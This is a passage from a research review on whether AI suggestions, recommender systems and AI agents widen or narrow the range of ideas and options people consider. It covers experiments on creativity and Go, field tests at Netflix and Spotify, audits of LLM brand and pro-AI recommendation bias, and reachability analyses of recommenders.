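Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for five everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe. For each object, participants ranked six example ideas by creativity and then added one idea. In the control condition, people had written all the examples. In the low-exposure conditions, two examples came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and in the high-exposure conditions more did. Only some participants saw labels on the AI ideas. Each new idea became an example for the next people in the same condition, in chains of 20, so the researchers could see how the pool of ideas changed over time.

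Ideas were more varied with high exposure to AI ideas than in the control condition. Diversity was measured as the median distance between pairs of embeddings in random samples of 50 ideas. The difference in diversity, reported as *Cliff's delta*, was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not. When every high-exposure sample is compared with every control sample, delta is the share of comparisons in which the high-exposure sample is more diverse minus the share in which it is less diverse. Without ties, a delta of 0.31 means the high-exposure sample was more diverse in about 65.5 percent of comparisons and less diverse in 34.5 percent.

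Cliff's delta measures how often one condition scores higher than the other but not by how much, and the difference was small. On a scale where two unrelated ideas are about 100 points apart, high exposure raised diversity by 1.2 points with labels and 0.8 without. The p-values of 0.001 also overstate certainty, because the researchers drew their samples repeatedly from the same pool of about a hundred ideas per object and condition. Low exposure made little difference, and the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the slight increase came with labeled or unlabeled ideas.

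In the control condition, diversity fell by about 0.39 points with each step along the chain, as people read one another's ideas and converged. With high exposure to AI ideas, it stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The AI ideas therefore seem to have kept people from converging as they did on their own. But they didn't make individual ideas more original, according to a program trained on human ratings.

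AI increased diversity here but reduced it in the story-writing experiments, which may be mostly because the control groups differed. Doshi and Hauser's control group saw no ideas, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group saw six from other participants, which had already started to make their ideas more alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that merely seeing AI ideas may have a different effect from working actively with a model. That may also contribute, but Doshi and Hauser's writers could only read the model's ideas too. The experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues had no condition in which people worked without examples, so it can't show whether AI ideas widen what people would think of alone. It also used a single short task, an old model and volunteers who mostly came from a newsletter for creative professionals or from internet forums.

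### Searching as a group

People may explore more widely alongside AI even if the group explores less. In Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, players looked for a hidden word, such as *compass*, and after each guess saw a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word's. Each player made ten guesses and passed the best one to the next player, for ten rounds. In the mixed games, Gemini 2.5 Flash played about half the rounds, and the researchers didn't tell people that some guesses might come from AI.

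People repeated fewer words when they played with AI than when they played only with other people, but mixed groups as a whole tried fewer different words than all-human groups. On average, 58 percent of the guesses in a mixed game were unique, compared with 37 percent in AI-only games and 86 percent when one person played all ten rounds alone. When the AI played without people, it stayed close to the previous best guess in 99 percent of rounds, even if that guess was poor.

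Part of the increase among people may have occurred because they made only about half the guesses in a mixed game, which left less room for repeats. The lower variety of the whole group isn't necessarily a loss, since a group closing in on one correct word should make similar guesses. Mixed groups had the best scores overall, though all-human groups had caught up by the last two rounds. Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 also beat either model alone, but by much less than combining Gemini with people.

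AI can also introduce an option that people then keep using without it. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes an experiment in which only 1 in 600 people discovered a counterintuitive strategy alone. When researchers placed three AI agents in the first generation of players, the strategy spread to people and lasted through four later generations that included no AI. The review also describes groups that rewrote one another's stories. All-AI groups started with the most varied stories, but mixed groups overtook them, probably because people preserved parts of the stories that the AI discarded. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that the result depends on which people and models are in a group, in what proportions, and how they are connected.

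### More viewpoints on the same decision

In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, Choi (2026) ran a small pilot to test whether AI broadens the reasoning behind a decision. The 29 participants advised a company that knew about a defect in its product but hadn't fully disclosed it to customers. Ten people could not use AI, ten could use it if they wished, and nine had to consult it before answering in their own words. Three coders counted the distinct perspectives in each answer, such as legal, technical or organizational ones, without knowing which group the answer came from.

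People who had to use AI mentioned an average of 2.30 perspectives, compared with 0.87 in each of the other groups. They also mentioned more counterarguments to their own position (1.96 versus 1.47 for people without AI), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Most people in all three groups recommended telling customers about the defect.

The pilot is weak evidence that AI caused the difference. Choi recruited each group separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Only nine people had to use AI, and their scores varied widely, so a few long lists of viewpoints could account for much of their higher average. The coders could count only what people wrote, and someone can repeat a legal point from a chatbot without giving it any weight. Choi also picked a dilemma most people would agree on, so the study had little chance of finding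 a change in their decisions.

### Alternatives to a two-way choice

An assistant can also suggest a third option when the first two look bad. For example, someone deciding whether to report a friend's cheating or stay silent might not think of giving the friend a day to confess. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two such options to each of 307 two-way dilemmas. One was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in a person or principle that the original options ignored. People wrote the new options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

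Five people then judged each dilemma. The most popular choice was one of the new options in 60.4 percent of the dilemmas with human-written additions and 62.2 percent of those with additions by GPT-5. Random choices would have produced about 50 percent, since two of the four options were new. The additions could therefore compete with the original options, but they were rarely the most popular choice in dilemmas about safety.

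People chose the new options about equally often whether a person or GPT-5 had written them, but language models chose GPT-5's more often. On average, 15 models chose a new option in 41 percent of the dilemmas where people had written the new options and 82 percent of those where GPT-5 had. This comparison is rough because people and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas. Even so, people who let a model choose for them may end up with an AI-written option more often than if they had chosen for themselves.

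Choi and colleagues also compared human and AI options for the same dilemmas. When evaluators compared pairs of options that changed the terms of a conflict, they preferred GPT-5's in 67.7 percent of its matchups and people's in 23.7 percent of theirs. GPT-5 and people were almost level on practicality, however, at 43.8 and 43.0 percent, which matters because a suggestion nobody can carry out doesn't give people another workable option. The human writers also had to get through at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, so the comparison may understate what people can come up with when the problem is their own.

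Participants saw the new options whether or not they wanted them. The study therefore shows that people take alternatives seriously when they see them, but it doesn't show that a typical conversation with an assistant would produce any.

### More information about the same candidates

Groups can overlook a good option because they talk mostly about facts that everyone already knows. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI facilitator helps. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated on ten qualities. All three members saw the same four ratings, and each also saw two that the others couldn't. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information made a different candidate look best.

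The facilitator, GPT-5, followed the group's text chat without knowing the candidates' ratings in advance. It could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another candidate when the group agreed too quickly. In some groups it messaged each member privately, and in others everyone saw the same messages.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
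| Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Facts about the best candidate that only one member had known and the group discussed, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups where all three members had enough information to identify the best candidate | 15 | 12 | 19 |

Facilitation added no candidates, because everyone knew all three from the start, but it did bring out more information when everyone saw the messages. With private messages, the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 facts was too small to distinguish from chance, yet those groups chose correctly just as often.

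More agreement may explain part of the improvement. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. They also sent nearly 60 percent more messages agreeing on a choice. Agreement helped in this task, which had a correct answer and a bonus for reaching it together. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether a facilitator helps when there is no correct answer. In that case, extra agreement could lead a group to drop a reasonable option too early.

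The facilitator's instructions also listed which qualities each member had private information about, so it could direct its questions accordingly. This advantage would be rare in a real meeting.

### New moves in Go

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and players soon had similar programs to study with. Records of professional games go back centuries, so researchers can check whether people's choices changed afterward.

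Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each game, they found the first move that made the sequence of play different from every earlier game in their records. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a novelty score, so games that departed earlier scored higher. After superhuman programs appeared, players left known sequences much earlier.

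Go players' moves also improved, as measured by the program KataGo. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the study's quality index. Afterward, the gap was only about 0.09 points.

Memorization of the programs' moves can't explain all of the change, because novelty and quality also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's top choice, and quality rose well after the opening, when almost every position is new. Some players may still have learned moves from programs with different top choices. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so its evidence that AI caused the change depends on how suddenly play changed.

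More recent research by Youngblood and colleagues suggests that superhuman AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption compared with four centuries of recorded games. The diversity of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AlphaGo, so AI can't have started the decline. It came as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones.

Some changes in how professionals play Go have lasted. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the fate of one area of the board depended on others. This dependence began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Modern professionals leave more conflicts unresolved at once, as the strongest programs do. This shows a change in the kind of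 position they are willing to play, but not that they choose among more openings.

Novelty can rise while diversity falls because novelty measures how much a game differs from past games, and diversity measures how much current games differ from one another. If every professional switched to the same new opening, most games would soon enter unfamiliar positions and score as novel, even though the openings had become more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) also found signs of convergence in online chess, where groups of players with more experience of using AI to analyze their games spread those games less evenly across openings.

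### What the cases share

In most of these cases, people started with a narrow range of options. The volunteers were copying one another's uses for a tire, the moral dilemmas offered only two choices, the hiring groups tended to discuss what everybody already knew, and Go players had been taught standard openings. AI is more likely to add new options in such situations than when several people would each have come up with different ideas alone.

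The AI also added to something people already had, such as their own guesses, private information or other participants' ideas. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that when a model supplied a few short ideas and people did all the writing, their hypotheses were slightly more varied than those of unaided writers.

People also nearly always made the final choice themselves. That alone isn't enough to prevent convergence, because the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study and the chess players did the same. None of the studies varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

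Except for the Go and chess players, people also either got the AI's input without having to seek it out or were required to use it. When Choi made AI optional for one group, six of the ten participants said they hadn't used it, one said they had, and three didn't answer. That group mentioned no more perspectives than the people who weren't allowed to use AI.

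## What happens when AI recommends or chooses for a person?

In most of the studies so far, people saw an AI's suggestions and then decided for themselves. Recommender systems have more influence, because they determine which few items in a catalogue a person sees first. AI agents can make the decision for the person.

*Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that recommendations account for 75 percent of what people watch on Netflix and 35 percent of the pages they visit on Amazon. These figures may overstate the influence, since people would have chosen some of the same things anyway. To find out what recommendations change, a company has to vary them at random and compare the results.

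### Field experiments on shopping and podcasts

A large North American retailer tested product recommendations on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013. Most of the 1.1 million visitors saw none. Roughly a tenth saw products that other people viewing the same item had also viewed, and another tenth saw products that people who bought that item had also bought.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, compared the groups using the *Gini coefficient*, which differs from the Gini–Simpson index. It is 0 if every kind of product sells equally well and close to 1 if a few kinds account for nearly all sales, so a higher value means less diversity. Both types of recommendation raised the coefficient, and those based on purchases raised it more. Recommendations increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular products more, so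 niche products lost market share.

Individual shoppers' purchases did not become more concentrated. Recommendations led people to new products, but similar shoppers found the same ones, as Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted. The evidence about individuals is weak, though, because most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks. That left little variety to measure, and the average individual coefficient was about 0.998 in every group.

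In a 2019 experiment, Spotify showed a shelf of ten podcast suggestions to about 850,000 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For half of them, a program chose the podcasts based on their music listening. The others saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports that personalized suggestions increased podcast plays per user by 29 percent. Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories each person played, measured by entropy, was 11.5 percent lower with personalized suggestions. But listeners differed more from one another, by about 6 percent on the researchers' measure. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended.

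The comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a list of hits. A list of hits steers people toward the same few shows, so personalized suggestions look diverse by comparison. Holtz and colleagues also point out that they measured categories of content, while earlier research mostly measured sales of products.

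Whether personalized suggestions widen or narrow the average range of podcasts each person plays depends on who is included in the average. If people who played no podcasts are counted as having zero range, the suggestions increased average range by 21 percent, because they led many more people to start listening.

### Better recommenders favor moderately popular titles

In the largest recent experiment, run between February and April 2025, Netflix kept some of the 8.6 million subscribers in the study on an old version of its recommender, while the others received each improvement as it was released. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) found in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that the improvements increased total viewing and moved it away from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles. The most obscure titles gained very little.

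Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the system recommends a hit unless it identifies a user as someone who would prefer something else. Suppose that 50 of every 100 subscribers would most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular film and 20 an obscure one. The system identifies 60 percent of the people who would most enjoy the moderately popular film and 10 percent of those who would most enjoy the obscure one. It therefore recommends the moderately popular film to 18 people, the obscure one to 2 and the hit to the other 80. If an update raises these rates to 80 and 15 percent, the system recommends the moderately popular film to 24 people, the obscure one to 3 and the hit to 73. The obscure film gains less than the moderately popular one because fewer people would like it best and the system has little viewing data to learn from.

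The researchers all worked for Netflix. They compared two versions of its recommender that were at most two months apart, so the result doesn't show what people would watch without a recommender. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) comes closer to showing this by estimating the effects of switching Netflix to a simpler system. Recommending by popularity would reduce viewing by 12 percent, and using an older personalization method would reduce it by 4 percent. Either change would also make viewing less diverse.

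The effect of recommendations also depends on the type of product. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated what happens as people follow recommendations more often. With music data from Last.fm, the range of items each person chose increased sharply under every recommender tested. With Amazon data, the same recommenders changed it only slightly, and some reduced it at moderate levels of use.

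### When a recommender never finds out what someone likes

A recommender learns from how people react to what it shows them, so it may never detect that someone would like a kind of content it rarely shows. A short-video platform found such a case by accident when it tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted short videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep.

Late-night use of a video platform rose by 14.75 percent during the week of a sleep-reminder campaign. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, conclude that the recommender system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. These users' reactions to the reminders revealed this. The system kept showing them related videos after the campaign, and their use of the platform stayed higher for several weeks. The campaign therefore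 widened what these users saw, though extra late-night viewing is poor evidence that it benefited them.

*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a mathematical model by the economist Samsun Knight in which people need some exposure to a style before they enjoy it but get bored with too much. In the model, a recommender that accurately predicts what people want today stops recommending unfamiliar styles too soon. A less accurate one leaves people more satisfied in the long run because it sometimes recommends something unfamiliar by mistake. Knight's example is hip-hop, which put off many rock listeners at first and might never have spread if an algorithm had based its recommendations on their early reactions. The model has not been tested on real listeners, and doing so would take many years.

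### Letting an agent choose between Facebook pages

Matz and colleagues studied what happens when an AI agent makes the choice itself. Their first study used data that 1,000 American Facebook users had shared for research between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers split 100 pages the person followed, such as those of musicians, brands and hobbies, into 50 random pairs, and GPT-4o picked one page from each pair. They used ten more followed pages to describe each person, so the data included 110,000 real choices by users about which pages to follow.

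A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalized agent received the person's age and gender, the ten other pages, and a 20-line summary of their status updates. The researchers compared both agents' picks with a random pick from each pair. The table gives the differences as *d*, the statistic used earlier for the writing experiments.

| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
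|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Spread across topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Variety in the personalities of the pages' followers | +0.12 | −0.09 |

Both agents favored popular pages, the generic one more strongly. The personalized agent reduced individual range more than the generic one did, on both measures. All these effects were small. The researchers dropped about 16 percent of the pairs because at least one agent, usually the generic one, failed to name either page.

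### Choosing films, books and podcasts

The second study included choices that people made themselves. Matz and colleagues asked 348 ChatGPT users to choose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues: 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Some participants saw each catalogue in random order. Others saw it in an order that GPT-5.2 had produced either for a general audience or for them personally.

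The order of the items had almost no effect on what people chose. Their picks were about equally varied in all three conditions, and the only significant difference was that people chose slightly more popular items with the personalized order than with the random one. The researchers therefore combined the three groups and compared them with agents that made the selection themselves.

AI could rearrange the whole catalogue without noticeably narrowing people's choices, as long as they could still see everything and choose for themselves. Letting the AI choose for them had much larger effects, a difference that matters for design.

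Matz and colleagues' result may not apply to larger catalogues. Calvano and colleagues describe research in which Amazon shoppers seldom looked beyond the first couple of search results, whereas Matz and colleagues' participants had to look further because they had to choose at least ten items from 150. The order of items probably matters more to someone choosing one kettle from thousands.

The agents in the second study used GPT-5-mini and picked as many items as the participant did. The generic agent again had no information about the participant, while the main personalized agent had a 20-line summary of the participant's ChatGPT history. Another version received the participant's own picks and chose more items from the rest of the catalogue. The researchers also compared picking the whole list at once with picking one item at a time.

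The table shows how many standard deviations each set of choices was from random picks. Zero means the same as random picks, and a lower number means less distinctive or less varied choices.

| Who chose | Distinctiveness | Spread across genres | Variety in the items' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | −0.63 | −0.36 | −0.46 |
| Generic agent, all at once | −2.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Generic agent, one at a time | −2.20 | −1.05 | −0.59 |
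| Agent with chat summary, all at once | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.62 |
| Agent with chat summary, one at a time | −0.26 | −0.49 | −0.84 |
| Agent with the person's picks, all at once | −0.76 | −0.39 | −0.72 |
| Agent with the person's picks, one at a time | −0.31 | −1.72 | −1.39 |

When agents picked the whole list at once, the generic agent's choices were far less distinctive than people's own but somewhat more varied. The agent with a chat summary made more distinctive choices than people did. Its choices were as spread across genres as people's, but their descriptions were more alike.

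Matz and colleagues call this a trade-off between distinctiveness and individual range. A generic agent has no profile to match, so it can pick famous titles from every genre. Each person gets a varied list, but everyone gets much the same one. A personalized agent may pick a lesser-known title because it fits the person's profile, but titles that fit the same profile tend to resemble one another.

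The trade-off is a tendency with exceptions. In the Facebook study, the generic agent reduced both distinctiveness and the spread across topics. In the second study, picking one item at a time removed the generic agent's advantage in variety.

An agent that picks a whole list can balance it, while one that picks a single item at a time may keep choosing the same sort of thing. For the agent that saw the person's picks, each new choice was added to the description of the person's taste, so early choices could influence later ones. This is a concern for everyday use because people usually want one film, not a list of twelve.

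People who chose unusual or varied items were generally no more likely than others to get such items from their personalized agents. The clearest exception was the agent that saw a person's own picks and chose the rest all at once.

### Why the two studies disagree

According to Columbia Business School's summary of an earlier version of the research, both generic and personalized agents push people toward mainstream options. That is still true in the first (Facebook) study. In the second study, the generic agent made choices less distinctive, and the personalized agent that saw the person's picks and chose the rest all at once made them slightly less distinctive. But the personalized agent with a chat summary made them more distinctive.

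The results differ at least partly because the studies used different comparisons. In the first study, nobody chose between the paired pages, so the researchers compared the agent with a coin toss. In the second study, the personalized agent's choices were also slightly less distinctive than random picks (−0.15), but they were more distinctive than the participants' choices, which leaned further toward popular titles (−0.63). If the Facebook users had chosen between the pages themselves, they might have leaned toward the popular ones too.

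The first study is also limited because it used pages that people already followed. They liked every page the agent could pick, so it could neither introduce something new nor make a bad choice. The study shows which of a person's existing tastes an agent would favor, but not which new interests it would lead them to.

Matz and colleagues treat the random picks in the second study as an upper limit on distinctiveness and variety, but an agent that deliberately picked the least popular titles would be more distinctive. The comparison also depends on the catalogue, which the researchers assembled with Claude Opus to include both famous and obscure titles. Adding more obscure titles would make random picks more distinctive, so people and agents would seem more conventional by comparison.

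The participants' own choices are the more useful comparison, but they aren't an ideal standard either. The agents received a description of every title, while few participants probably read all 150. People may have chosen familiar films partly because they didn't know what the others were about. If so, the personalized agent may have found obscure films they would have enjoyed. The researchers measured how popular and varied the choices were, which doesn't show whether people would have enjoyed the agent's picks.

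Both studies also used only OpenAI models and let the agent choose on its own. Many people instead ask for a few suggestions, reject some and then decide. Matz and colleagues say future research should test whether this back-and-forth weakens or strengthens the effects.

### What assistants recommend when nobody supplies a list

When a user asks an open question, such as which cordless drill to buy, the assistant must both come up with the options and choose among them. Researchers audit these recommendations by sending models many questions and tallying the answers. No one buys anything in these audits, so they measure what a user would see but not what the user would choose.

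As described earlier, Malthouse and colleagues found that six models left out several well-known brands. The brands the models recommended also varied very little. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 lists of cordless drills, and no other brand did. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, so this weakness is not limited to old systems.

Describing a need brought back some of the missing brands. Craftsman appeared in 35.4 percent of lists when the requests described particular buyers, such as someone who watches YouTube tutorials and then spends the weekend building things. It appeared in 81.3 percent when the requests used language from Craftsman's marketing. Describing a need helped L.L.Bean's jackets much less. Explaining what a product is for can therefore give a user a wider choice, but it doesn't always work.

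*Popularity bias*, the tendency to recommend what is already popular, explains only some of these choices. Consumers think of Disney's cruises more readily than Viking's, but the models often recommended Viking and almost never Disney. For drills and jackets, they favored expensive brands over mass-market ones. Google search volume predicted a brand's place in the lists better than advertising, news coverage or online discussion did. This doesn't show that searches cause recommendations, since both may reflect public interest in a brand.

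Older models also showed only moderate popularity bias when they knew a user's tastes. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, gave ChatGPT-4 lists of books that people liked and asked it to recommend more. The recommended books averaged 40 user interactions in the researchers' data, compared with 138 for a list of the most popular books and about 6 for random picks. Across all users, its top-ten lists included 1,004 of the 2,234 books. Coverage was lower for films, at 553 of 1,862. In Matz and colleagues' second study, the generic agent favored popular titles much more than the personalized one did, so models may favor them mainly when they know little about the user.

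### Brands and countries

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) tested whether recommendations change with the type of person asking. They wrote 207 questions on each of ten topics, for nine kinds of user, such as people on a budget or people who care about the environment. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 and recorded the top five recommendations in each answer.

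On average, each model's most common recommendation for a topic appeared in 70 to 76 percent of its answers. Tesla appeared in about nine in ten answers about electric cars from all three models. Rienecker and colleagues see this as a sign that the models respond too little to users' different needs.

The rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many good options exist. There are few large smartphone makers, so a good list of five will nearly always include Samsung. The more open topics produced less repetition, and no city appeared in more than 51.2 percent of any model's answers about weekend trips. A brand can also appear on every list while the other four places change to suit the user.

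The American models also favored American options. Among universities that came up fairly often, GPT-4o recommended American ones about nine times as often as European ones and almost never recommended Asian ones. By comparison, the top ten of one well-known world ranking included five European universities, four American and one Asian. DeepSeek also favored American universities, but for weekend trips it recommended European cities more often than American ones.

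Some of this may be because the models answered as if the user were American, since the questions were in English and didn't say where the user lived. Gemini's most common suggestion for a weekend trip was Asheville, North Carolina, which makes sense for someone in Atlanta but not for someone in Sweden, where the researchers ran the study. The assumption matters more for universities and hotel chains, because users are less likely to notice it. The models date from 2024, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

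### AI in advice about study, work and investment

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five ranked suggestions about what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest or what kind of startup to found. None of the 100 questions mentioned AI, but 75 percent of the lists included it, usually in first place. It appeared in nearly every list about studies or startups, in 61 percent of those about careers and in 41 percent of those about investments.

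Trabelsi and colleagues do not call this result a bias, because nobody knows how often good advice should mention AI. AI may be a sensible suggestion for many people. But if thousands of students ask the same question, nearly all will see AI on the list, and most will see it at the top, whatever their interests. The researchers used settings that make a model give its most likely answer, so ordinary chats may produce more variety.

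To test for bias, the researchers asked the models to estimate salaries and checked the estimates against American government records. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11 percent on average and for similar jobs outside AI by 3.5 percent. When the researchers swapped only the job titles, an AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10 percent, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7 percent more.

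The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programs award, by about 28 percent more than they did for similar computing programs. A student who asks an assistant to compare an AI course with another course may therefore see both options but get too favorable a picture of the AI course.

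## Which options can a person still get from the system?

An option that a system never suggests may still be available to someone who asks differently. In Malthouse and colleagues' study, L.L.Bean's jackets usually appeared only when the request used the brand's marketing phrases. To find out which options a person could get, researchers have to change what the user does and see whether the output changes.

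### Reachability in recommender systems

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, developed a test of this kind for recommender systems. They call an item *reachable* for a user if the system would recommend it after some change the user is allowed to make. The researcher decides which changes count, such as editing old ratings or rating five newly suggested films. A user's *recourse* is the share of unseen items that the user can reach. A system's *availability* is the share of all items that at least one user can reach.

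Dean and colleagues applied the test to *matrix factorization*, a common method that describes each film and each user with a list of numbers. To predict a rating, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the matching number for the film and adds up the results. It recommends the films with the highest predicted ratings. New ratings from the user change the user's numbers and therefore the recommendations.

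Suppose a system describes each user and each film with two numbers, one for westerns and one for comedy. For simplicity, the user's numbers are the ratings, from 1 to 5, that they gave one western and one comedy, and they can change both. Three films are left to recommend: a western (1, 0), a comedy (0, 1) and a comic western (0.5, 0.5). The western's score is the user's western rating, the comedy's score is the comedy rating, and the comic western's score is the average of the two. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it, so the comic western can tie for the highest score but never have the highest score alone, even if the user would like it best.

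Dean and colleagues proved a general version of this. If each film is a point on a graph, a system that recommends one film at a time can only recommend films at the outer corners of the cloud of points. The comic western lies halfway between the other two films, so it is not at a corner and the system cannot recommend it.

Many systems choose partly at random, so Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, calculate the highest probability that a user could be shown an item, across all the actions the user is allowed to take. In the simplest version of their selection rule, the system picks each film with a probability proportional to its weight, which is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the film's score. With ratings of 5 for the western and 3 for the comedy, the three scores are 5, 3 and 4, and the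 weights are about 148, 20 and 55.

| User's ratings (western, comedy) | Chance of the new western | Chance of the new comedy | Chance of the comic western |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| 5, 5 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1, 5 | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |

The user can raise the comedy's chance from 9.0 to 86.7 percent by changing both ratings, but no pair of ratings raises the comic western's chance above 33.3 percent.

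### What the audits found

Dean and colleagues audited systems trained on 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the website MovieLens. When a system used 16 numbers to describe each film, they could confirm that about 60 percent of the films were available to users who had rated fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, the figure was about 99 percent. These are minimums, because their quick test can miss some available films. Films that failed the test tended to have fewer and lower ratings. A film that the system never recommends will collect few new ratings, which may keep it unavailable.

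Using more numbers to describe each film doesn't help every user, because steering a more complex system takes more ratings. Complex systems gave more recourse than simpler ones to people with long rating histories, but less to people with short histories. When users could react to only five new films, they had slightly more recourse if the films were chosen at random than if they were the five with the highest predicted ratings.

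Curmei and colleagues used reachability to check whether users could overcome a system's preference for highly rated films. They compared matrix factorization with a neighborhood method, which predicts a user's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films. Under both, a film's usual chance of being recommended was closely correlated with its average rating (0.87 for matrix factorization and 0.95 for the neighborhood method). When they instead calculated each film's chance if users did everything possible to get it recommended, the correlation fell to 0.57 for matrix factorization but barely changed for the neighborhood method, at 0.94. Users of the neighborhood method could therefore do little to overcome the bias.

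A system can make accurate predictions and still keep every item within reach. Curmei and colleagues proved that adding one well-chosen number per film can make every film reachable without changing any current prediction, as long as users can change enough ratings. In the example, the comic western would get a third number, and the user would need to be able to rate another film like it.

Search tools that use embeddings have a related limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the length of an embedding limits how many different combinations of documents can appear as the top results, whatever the query. Two documents might each be easy to find, yet no query would return them together at the top, which could matter to someone who needs to compare them.

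### Reachable in theory and in practice

Curmei and colleagues describe reachability as necessary but not sufficient, because the maximum assumes a user who knows how the system works and acts strategically. In the example, the user gets an 86.7 percent chance of seeing the comedy only by giving one star to a western they loved, which removes nearly all westerns from their recommendations. Someone who has never heard of the comedy has no reason to try this. Participants in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), a study of interfaces that give users more control, stressed that people also need to see that their actions have an effect.

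Reaching an item can also take a long time. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents click through simulated recommenders to find particular kinds of films and toys. After 20 rounds, a team of agents had found 19.6 percent of the war films but only 6.8 percent of the film noir. Even after 200 rounds, the best team had found about 55 percent of its targets.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the 55 percent as a limit of the recommender, but the agents may have searched badly. Under all five recommenders in their 20-round tests with films, 100 agents clicking at random found more targets than 26 specially developed agents. A failed search doesn't prove that an item is unreachable, though an ordinary user would probably find far less than either group of agents.

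Other people's behavior can also change what a user sees. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends reachability to repeated interactions and measures how much other users can alter a person's recommendations. Matrix factorization gave people greater reachability than a recurrent neural network did, but it also left their recommendations more exposed to other users' actions.

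Reachability limits only what a person can get through that particular system. A person can still find an unreachable film through a friend or another website. *AgentRecommender* (2026) presents a recommender that users can run themselves to find new items on a service without the provider's cooperation. An item that the official recommender can't show may therefore still be in the person's feasible set.

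### Testing what a language model can produce

A user can type almost anything into a language model, so researchers can't calculate the best result over all possible prompts. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) estimate it from samples instead. They call a model *controllable* over a range of outputs if users can reach all of them from any starting prompt. They found that current models were rarely controllable, even on simple tasks.

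Researchers have also worked out how many samples a test needs. If answers fall into ten categories, 104 random samples give at least a 95 percent chance of seeing every category that has a 5 percent or higher chance of coming up in each sample. This guarantee applies only to the kinds of prompts sampled, so a cleverer prompt might still produce an answer that never appeared in the test.

Park studies the narrower question of whether a company can get a vendor's model to change its recommendation when the company's circumstances change. Park's *behavioural feasible set* is the range of recommendations the model can be made to give. More precisely, it contains every set of probabilities over the possible recommendations that lies within a certain distance of the model's usual probabilities.

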